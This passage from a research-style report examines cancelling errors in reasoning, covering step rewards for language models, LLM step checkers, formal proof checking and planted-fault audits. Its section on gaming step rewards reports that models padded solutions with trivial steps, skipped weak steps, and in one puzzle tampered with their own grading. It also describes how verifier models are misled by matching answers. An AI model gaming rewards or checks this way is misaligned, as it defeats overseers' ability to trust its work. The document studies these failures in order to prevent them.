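| Human-written solutions, then rewards for steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The researchers emphasise the contrast between 12.4% and 3.8%, but the middle row suggests that rewarding steps was not the main reason for it. Training first on human-written solutions worked as well, provided a second model chose among the attempts. When the most common answer was used instead, the middle row's figure rose from 3.7% to 12.1%. The figures are also uncertain. The 12.4% could be from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether both human raters or only one had to find an error.

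Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each problem, which any valid method could satisfy. For example, a proof that a shape is a square would not earn full marks for showing only that the four sides are equal, because a rhombus has equal sides too. Gemini then marked sample solutions, and a small model learned to imitate its marks. The small model's marks replaced the reward of 1 or 0 during training.

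| Result | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Verified score on AIME 2024, 1,024 attempts | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Gap between standard and verified scores | 31.2 points | 21.3 points |
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that did not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. The count in the last row rose by 76%, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer solutions with more room for harmless slips. That category can also include errors that cancel, so these could account for some of the increase, but the published counts do not list them separately.

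The improvement is large, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, marked the training examples and judged the final results. Mang and colleagues checked its verdicts against human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but they could not tell how much of the benefit came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's own ability. Also, 17.6% of the solutions that the small marking model gave full marks were flawed.

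### How models game step rewards

A model whose steps are scored can learn to raise its score without reasoning any better. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 1, 1, 0.4 and 1, an average of 0.85. The model could raise the average to 0.94 by adding six trivial steps that each score 1, or to 1 by leaving out the weak step.

Both tricks have occurred in training. When Ye and colleagues added average step scores to the final-answer reward, the model wrote long, repetitive solutions, and its accuracy over five benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for final-answer rewards alone. When Ding and colleagues rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error, their model wrote only the steps it was confident about and skipped the rest, so the reward encouraged the jumps in reasoning it was meant to prevent.

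Ye and colleagues avoided this by using step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. They had the model write more solutions than they trained on, then kept the right-answer solutions with the highest step scores, along with either the lowest-scoring or a random selection of the wrong-answer ones. The reward still depended only on the final answer, so padding a selected solution did not increase its reward.

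This filter raised accuracy from 49.9% to 51.7% and lowered the flawed share of correct answers from 8% to 6%. That share had fallen much more, from 26% to 8%, with ordinary training. The filter was fairly crude. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

Ding and colleagues reduced the reward for flawed correct solutions. A sound correct solution earns 1, a flawed correct one 0 and a wrong one −1. In the first group of eight, the flawed correct solution now scores +0.13 instead of +1. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, a flawed correct solution's score turns negative. In the second group, where every attempt is flawed, the one that reaches the correct answer still scores +2.65, because the formula compares each attempt's reward with the others in its group. The researchers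 wanted this, since they had found that flawed correct solutions help a model early in training and hold it back later.

With this penalty, the accuracy of a model with 32 billion parameters rose from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024. According to an automatic judge, the share of its correct answers that had flawed solutions fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. On the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond, where guessing is easy, that share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%. People who read 20 correct answers from each model also found fewer flawed solutions with the penalty, 2 instead of 4 on AIME 2024 and 7 instead of 10 on GPQA Diamond, but these samples were tiny. The automatic judge had also labelled the data used to train the model that applied the penalty, so the improvement may partly reflect how that judge labels solutions.

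### Results from 2026

Several newer methods use step scores more cautiously. *H²R* (2026) describes a reward that counts the quality of the reasoning only if the final answer is right. Without this condition, 34.2% of wrong responses received high scores for their reasoning. The condition stops a model from earning rewards for plausible but unsound reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, but it also gives no credit for sound reasoning followed by a late mistake that makes the answer wrong.

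*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) provides evidence that a single final answer is often a noisy measure of the reasoning before it. Researchers kept the first 90% of each reasoning trace and had the model finish it again. Some traces that had led to right answers now led to wrong ones, and a substantial fraction of the failed traces had been on the way to a correct solution.

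A model's reasoning can look better without its answers becoming more accurate. *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (2026) based part of the reward on a rough measure of how fully a model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy on 438 test questions fell from 56.6% to 55.9%, a difference of three answers. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares several ways of scoring steps and finds that only one improved average accuracy substantially over training on final answers. It concludes that the quality of the step scores is critical.

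*Right in the Right Way* (2026) adds a reward for solutions that resemble human ones. A second model learns to distinguish human solutions from machine-written ones, and the first gets a larger reward when the second classifies its solutions as human. The test was a number puzzle in which the model could tamper with its own grading. Training on the final result alone quickly taught the model to cheat. With the added reward, cheating rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, even though 10% of the human examples also contained cheating. The second model probably learned that cheating had become a sign of machine-written work. This defence works only if faults are more common in the model's solutions than in the human ones, so it would do little against a mistake that people make just as often.

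## Audit designs that expose cancelling faults, compared across the cases

Rewarding good steps works only if there is a way to distinguish them from bad ones, which is harder when the final answer is right. People have still found cancelling faults in many fields, using several methods. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What cancelled | Why | What exposed it | Effect of a single repair |
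|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's subtangent | Treating the curve as straight; dropping dy² | Structure | Berkeley's line-by-line reading | 2 becomes 2.1 or 1.91 (for dx = 0.21) |
| Drude's Lorenz number | Heat capacity too large; electron speed too small | Structure, plus an accidental factor-of-two slip | Measured heat capacities and thermopower | Correcting the heat capacity gives about a hundredth of the measured value |
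| Waste Management's accounts | One-time gains; old misstatements | Intent | The auditor knew; the SEC later described it in a complaint | Reporting the gains separately would have left the old misstatements in the books |
| US energy forecasts | Errors in GDP; errors in energy intensity | Partly arithmetic, partly accident | Comparing each component with later data | In the 15% example, an error of about 2% becomes 15% |
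| Climate models and past warming | Aerosol cooling; climate sensitivity | Possibly tuning (disputed) | Comparing many models' components | In the two-model example, 0.8 K becomes 1.28 K or 0.5 K |
| Clouds in FGOALS-f3-L | Too little cloud; too much water and ice in it | Possibly tuning | Changing one cloud property at a time | Correcting water and ice raises the net error from 0.9 to about 9 W/m² |
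| Abortion and crime | Missing controls; inaccurate abortion data | Accident, if the new data are right | Checking the published code | Adding the controls halves the estimate for violent crime |
| File with a misnamed field | The same wrong name in two pieces of code | Structure | Comparing the file with its documentation | The program cannot find the field |
| Counting problem (invented) | Two counts, each one too low | Accident | Checking each count | 35 becomes 36 or 34 |

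The reason for a cancellation largely determines which audit will find it. Changing the numbers breaks an accidental cancellation but not a structural one. A tuned model tends to fail on data it was not tuned to match. A deliberate offset is harder to find because the person who made it may know which checks to expect.

### Measuring the parts

The simplest audit is to report the gross error beside the net error. This requires a true value for every component, and the result depends on how finely the auditor divides the total. In the sales forecast at the start, the north was 10 machines too high and the south 10 too low, for a gross error of 20. Suppose the south consists of two cities, and the forecast was 30 too low in one and 20 too high in the other. The south as a whole is still 10 too low, but the gross error is now 60. The auditor should therefore divide the total down to the level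 at which people use the figures.

Checking components before the result is known requires independent data, such as payslips for a wages account. Energy intensity calculated from total energy use is not independent, nor is aerosol cooling inferred from past warming, because each is derived from the result itself.

Checking components also misses anything left off the list. In O'Hagan's machine, an auditor could measure the efficiency perfectly and still not notice that the model leaves out friction.

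### Using a second outcome

A second result can replace direct measurement if the components affect it differently. Suppose the machines sell for $1,000 in the north and $1,200 in the south. The forecast of 50 in each region implied revenue of $110,000, but actual revenue was $112,000. If the errors in the two regional forecasts are a and b, the totals give

$$a + b = 0 \qquad 1000a + 1200b = -2000$$

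The only solution is a = 10 and b = −10, so the two totals are enough to find both regional errors. If the price were the same in both regions, revenue would add no information. With prices of $1,000 and $1,010, the revenue forecast would be only $100 too low, and a small bookkeeping mistake could hide that difference.

Drude's thermopower was a good second result to check because it depends on the electrons' heat capacity but not on their speed. Such a test needs a theory that connects the components to both results, and if that theory is wrong too, the equations give wrong values for the components' errors. Faults can also cancel in both results, which is more likely when there are many more components than results.

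### Changing inputs and repairing one part at a time

Changing the inputs often takes little effort. In the counting problem, ending the range at 48 instead of 50 exposes the faulty method. The auditor needs to know the right answer for the new input, or at least how it should differ from the old answer. Changing the inputs won't expose the misnamed field or any other structural cancellation.

Correcting a single component can expose both accidental and structural cancellations. The auditor needs the component's correct value and a way to recalculate everything that depends on it. If the result gets worse, either another fault remains or the correction is wrong, so the auditor also needs evidence for the correction that does not depend on the result. If the result does not change, the error did not affect it.

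Each additional fault doubles the number of combinations to test. Drude's three errors allow eight versions of his calculation, and ten errors would allow 1,024. Instead of testing every combination, an auditor can repair each known fault alone and then all of them together. If the fully repaired result is wrong, there is another fault, but even if it is right, there could still be another pair that cancels.

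### Reworking the problem independently

Someone who solves a problem from scratch will not copy the first person's slips, but comparing only the two answers is another outcome check. In the counting problem, both people get 35, so they have to compare the intermediate values, 41 and 6 against 40 and 5, to find the errors.

*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) provides some evidence that comparing the reasoning helps. Researchers collected about 38,300 sets of five language-model responses, each set answering one question, and tried to predict when the most common answer in a set was wrong. Comparing the reasoning in the responses worked better than counting how many answers agreed, but only by about 5% on average. In one example, four of five responses wrongly called an actor American but disagreed about who he was. The study measured how well the comparison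 predicts wrong answers, not how well it finds errors behind right ones.

Independent workers can still make the same mistake, especially if they share a data source or misread an ambiguous question in the same way. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines five solutions by the same model and keeps the steps that recur. This works because flawed steps tend to appear in only one solution, but a mistake that recurs across solutions would also be kept.

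### Checking the steps with language models

Step checking doesn't require a second solution, but the reader must be able to recognise a bad step. Language models are much cheaper than experts, so their accuracy in spotting bad steps matters a great deal.

Early models were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning. In 2023, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* tested five models on finding mistakes in reasoning about simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. The best, GPT-4, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases. People without special training agreed with each other almost perfectly on the same kind of task.

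ProcessBench then made the task harder, with 3,400 solutions to mostly competition-level problems. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), models trained to score steps often did worse than general models asked to criticise a solution. The best open model was about as good as GPT-4o but worse than o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

Wang and colleagues directly tested how well models detect flawed solutions that reach correct answers, using 453 solutions that people had checked. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the checker flags. If a checker flags 50 solutions and 30 of them are among the 60 flawed ones, these shares are 60% and 50%, and the F1 score is 0.55. The two large open models they tested scored poorly, and even GPT-4o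 did not reach a satisfactory score.

PRMBench, another collection of flawed solutions, covers redundant steps, invalid steps and missing conditions. Ling and colleagues gave 600 of its items to four smaller recent models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models identified the first error 58 to 66% of the time.

The strongest models of 2026 do better but still miss many flaws when the answer is right. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, planted flaws in solutions to school and competition problems while keeping the answers correct. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or substituted a circular argument. GPT-5 detected 51.6% of the flawed solutions, and Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, detected 83.4%. All nine could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves.

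People noticed 74.5%, but the comparison favours them because they had only the easier school problems. Some of the flaws are also debatable. Models did worst on solutions with a missing step, and people did little better than chance on these. The instructions were to deduct marks for such gaps, but a reader who can easily fill one may not consider it an error.

Deleted steps cause the same difficulty in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), where models passed 78 to 99% of solutions that lacked a required calculation. The models were asked only whether the answer followed, so passing a solution that omits an obvious step is defensible. Passing a solution that contains an invented fact is less defensible, and the largest model flagged only 29% of those.

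In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) made more mechanical changes to 720 solutions with correct answers. The table shows the share that each of three models accepted.

| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
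| The same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle made no measurable difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 were also more lenient when the wrong answer appeared throughout the solution, even though this damages more of the reasoning. They seem to have checked mainly whether the steps agreed with the answer.

Wen and colleagues used the small model R1-distill to judge the steps, and their CoT-Pass@K results suggested that training on final answers improves reasoning. Those results now look less secure. But the planted changes may be a harsh test, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check whether each altered number mattered to later steps. The models do respond to something in real solutions, since Qwen3.6 approved 95% of correct answers from newer models but only 62% of those from older ones.

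Detection also depends on the kind of flaw. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that o4-mini caught altered steps more often when they contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions and roots. It was more likely to accept steps made up of procedural phrases like "substitute" and "cancel", which are harder to check than a calculation.

### Does knowing the right answer help the checker?

A checker who knows the right answer can tell immediately that a solution with a different answer contains an error. When errors cancel, the answers match, so the checker finds no error this way and may become less careful.

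Yeadon and colleagues tested this with eight models and their 237 physics solutions. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of sound solutions passed. Random guessing would score 0.5. Giving the models the right answer raised their balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.796 on average. Nearly all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers.

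Of the 24 solutions with a correct final answer but a false step, the models flagged about 52% when they weren't given the correct answer and about 44% when they were. This drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that having the answer helped. Without it, the models also flagged about a third of the sound solutions, so a flag on a solution with a correct answer was weak evidence of an error. A program that ignored the steps and flagged every wrong answer would miss all 24 solutions, yet it would score 0.888, higher than any of the eight models scored without the answer.

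The researchers then told seven of the models that a wrong answer was correct. When that answer matched a flawed solution's answer, the models flagged far fewer errors than when given no answer. Fable 5 flagged 19% of these flawed solutions, down from 83%. The models passed 98 of the 177 cases in which they had previously located the exact faulty step. When the supplied answer contradicted a sound solution, the models raised many new false alarms and usually blamed a step in the middle. This matters in practice because answer keys contain mistakes, including some the researchers had found in this benchmark.

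The effect is not universal. In the PRMBench experiment by Ling and colleagues, knowing the right answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and only a tiny one in the other. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) even used the right answer to help find errors. Their method tries different combinations of "true" and "false" labels for the steps and favours those that make the right answer more likely. It labelled 91 to 96% of steps correctly on logic puzzles with planted errors, compared with 69% at best for ordinary prompting, but only 61 to 75% on school mathematics. Cancelling errors would probably make it less accurate still, because a solution that contains them already leads to the right answer with every step labelled "true".

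When looking for compensating errors, it is safer to withhold the answer key and remove the solution's final line. A capable model can still solve the problem itself, and Sun and colleagues found that models often did this and then only checked whether the answers matched. In four open models, the researchers replaced the internal activity produced by a valid answer with activity produced by an invalid one, and many verdicts flipped even though the steps were the same.

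Showing the checker one step at a time, with only what came before it, makes this shortcut harder. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) give another reason to try this in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, where models often wrote an invalid proof step but rejected the same step when shown it in isolation. But false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, it will flag 46% of sound 12-step solutions.

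Even a perfect step checker would pass many of the shortcuts Ren and colleagues described, because a shortcut need not contain a false step.

### Formal proof checking

A formal proof is written in a language with fixed rules, so a computer can check every step. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) explains that this suits language models because the checker, a small program that people have verified, rejects any invalid proof. It therefore does not matter if a model sometimes writes nonsense.

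Formal checking also prevents errors from cancelling inside a proof. A formal proof for the counting problem could not use the claim that there are 40 whole numbers from 10 to 50, because that claim is false and cannot be proved, whatever the final answer is.

Computer-checked proofs used to take experts years to write, but AI has made the work much faster. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The original proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long and took people months to verify.

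Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that these proofs cover only 239 ways of running the libraries, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a particular processor and operating system. They establish that the programs will not crash or misuse memory, but a program that does neither could still add up an invoice wrongly.

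A checker confirms that a proof establishes its theorem, but not that the theorem is the one people wanted. In the earlier discount example, if the code and its formal specification both apply the discount only above $100, a valid proof will show that they agree, and the shop will still overcharge a customer whose order is exactly $100. The misnamed field could also pass, because the program does read back whatever it saves, and a theorem limited to that property doesn't test whether the field's name matches the documentation.

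People therefore still have to read the theorem, even if nobody reads the proof. Wang and colleagues note that translating ordinary mathematical statements into formal ones is difficult, which limits how widely the method applies.

In science, the assumptions can be wrong too. A proof checker would have rejected Drude's factor-of-two slip, because it contradicted his own model, but accepted his false assumption that electrons behave like an ordinary gas. Correcting the slip alone would have lowered his prediction to half the measured value, and physicists would have needed experiments to find the other errors.

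### Planting pairs of faults

An audit may find nothing because the work is sound or because the audit is weak. To tell the difference, an auditor can plant known faults and count how many the reviewers find. To test for compensating errors, the auditor should plant faults in pairs that together leave the result unchanged, but that change it if only one is repaired. The auditor should also include sound work, because reviewers who flag everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

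Suppose reviewers find 12 of 40 planted pairs. The estimated detection rate is 30%, but 40 is a small sample. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Taşaltı and colleagues also use:

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p is the share found, n is the number planted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 40, the interval runs from 18% to 45%. If the reviewers had found 120 of 400 pairs, it would run from 26% to 35%.

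The detection rate helps to estimate how many real pairs exist. If the same reviewers also find six real pairs, a rate of 30% implies about 20 in total. Rates of 45% and 18% imply about 13 and 33, and the true uncertainty is greater because finding six also depends partly on luck. Finding no real pairs would not be very reassuring, because reviewers with a 30% detection rate would miss all of eight real pairs about 6% of the time.

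The auditor also has to decide what counts as finding a pair. Suppose it means noticing at least one of the two faults, and reviewers notice each fault independently with probability q. If they find 30% of pairs, then 1 − (1 − q)² = 0.3, so q is about 16%. They would notice both faults in less than 3% of pairs and only one fault in about 27%. When they notice only one, they might repair it alone and make a correct result wrong. Auditors should therefore report separately how often reviewers find one fault and how often they find both.

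These estimates assume that planted faults are as easy to find as real ones. Planted faults can be easier to find because they clash with the surrounding text. For example, Taşaltı and colleagues deleted the last quarter of a solution's steps, which left a visible gap before the answer. Reviewers may also look harder if they know that some faults are planted.

Planted faults can be harder to find than real ones if the auditor makes them subtle or puts them where people rarely make mistakes, because experienced reviewers know where real errors tend to occur. But some real pairs come from a single misunderstanding, and a reviewer who shares it will see nothing wrong with either fault. Auditors could make the test more realistic by copying pairs that people found and corrected in past work, although this leaves out the pairs nobody found.

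None of the language model studies described here planted pairs of errors that cancel. Their detection rates are for other kinds of flaw, so it is still unknown how often models would notice such pairs.

### Cost, and when an outcome check is enough

An audit is worth doing if it prevents more harm than it costs. Suppose 5% of a firm's correct-looking results hide a fault that will eventually cost $2,000, and a check finds half of these faults in time to prevent the loss. The check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $2,000 = $50 per result, so the firm should pay at most that much per result for it. The firm should pay less if its staff must spend time resolving false alarms.

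Gross errors and changed inputs take little work to examine when the data already exist, so they are a sensible place to start. Expert reading and independent reworking take more. Testing a checker with planted faults can require fairly little computing. In the study by Taşaltı and colleagues, this test used about a sixth as much of the main judge's computing as the comparison of older and newer models. Checking steps with a language model does not always take less computing than having it solve the problem. Sun and colleagues found that models wrote more when grading flawed solutions with right answers than when solving problems, whereas people spent less time grading than solving.

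An outcome check is enough when people need only the result and can test it directly every time. For example, substituting a claimed solution into an equation shows whether it is correct, regardless of how anyone found it.

The case for a process check is stronger when people will use the components separately, apply the method under new conditions, or change part of the work later. It is strongest when people must rely on the next result before anyone can check it, as with a forecast of the climate in 2100.
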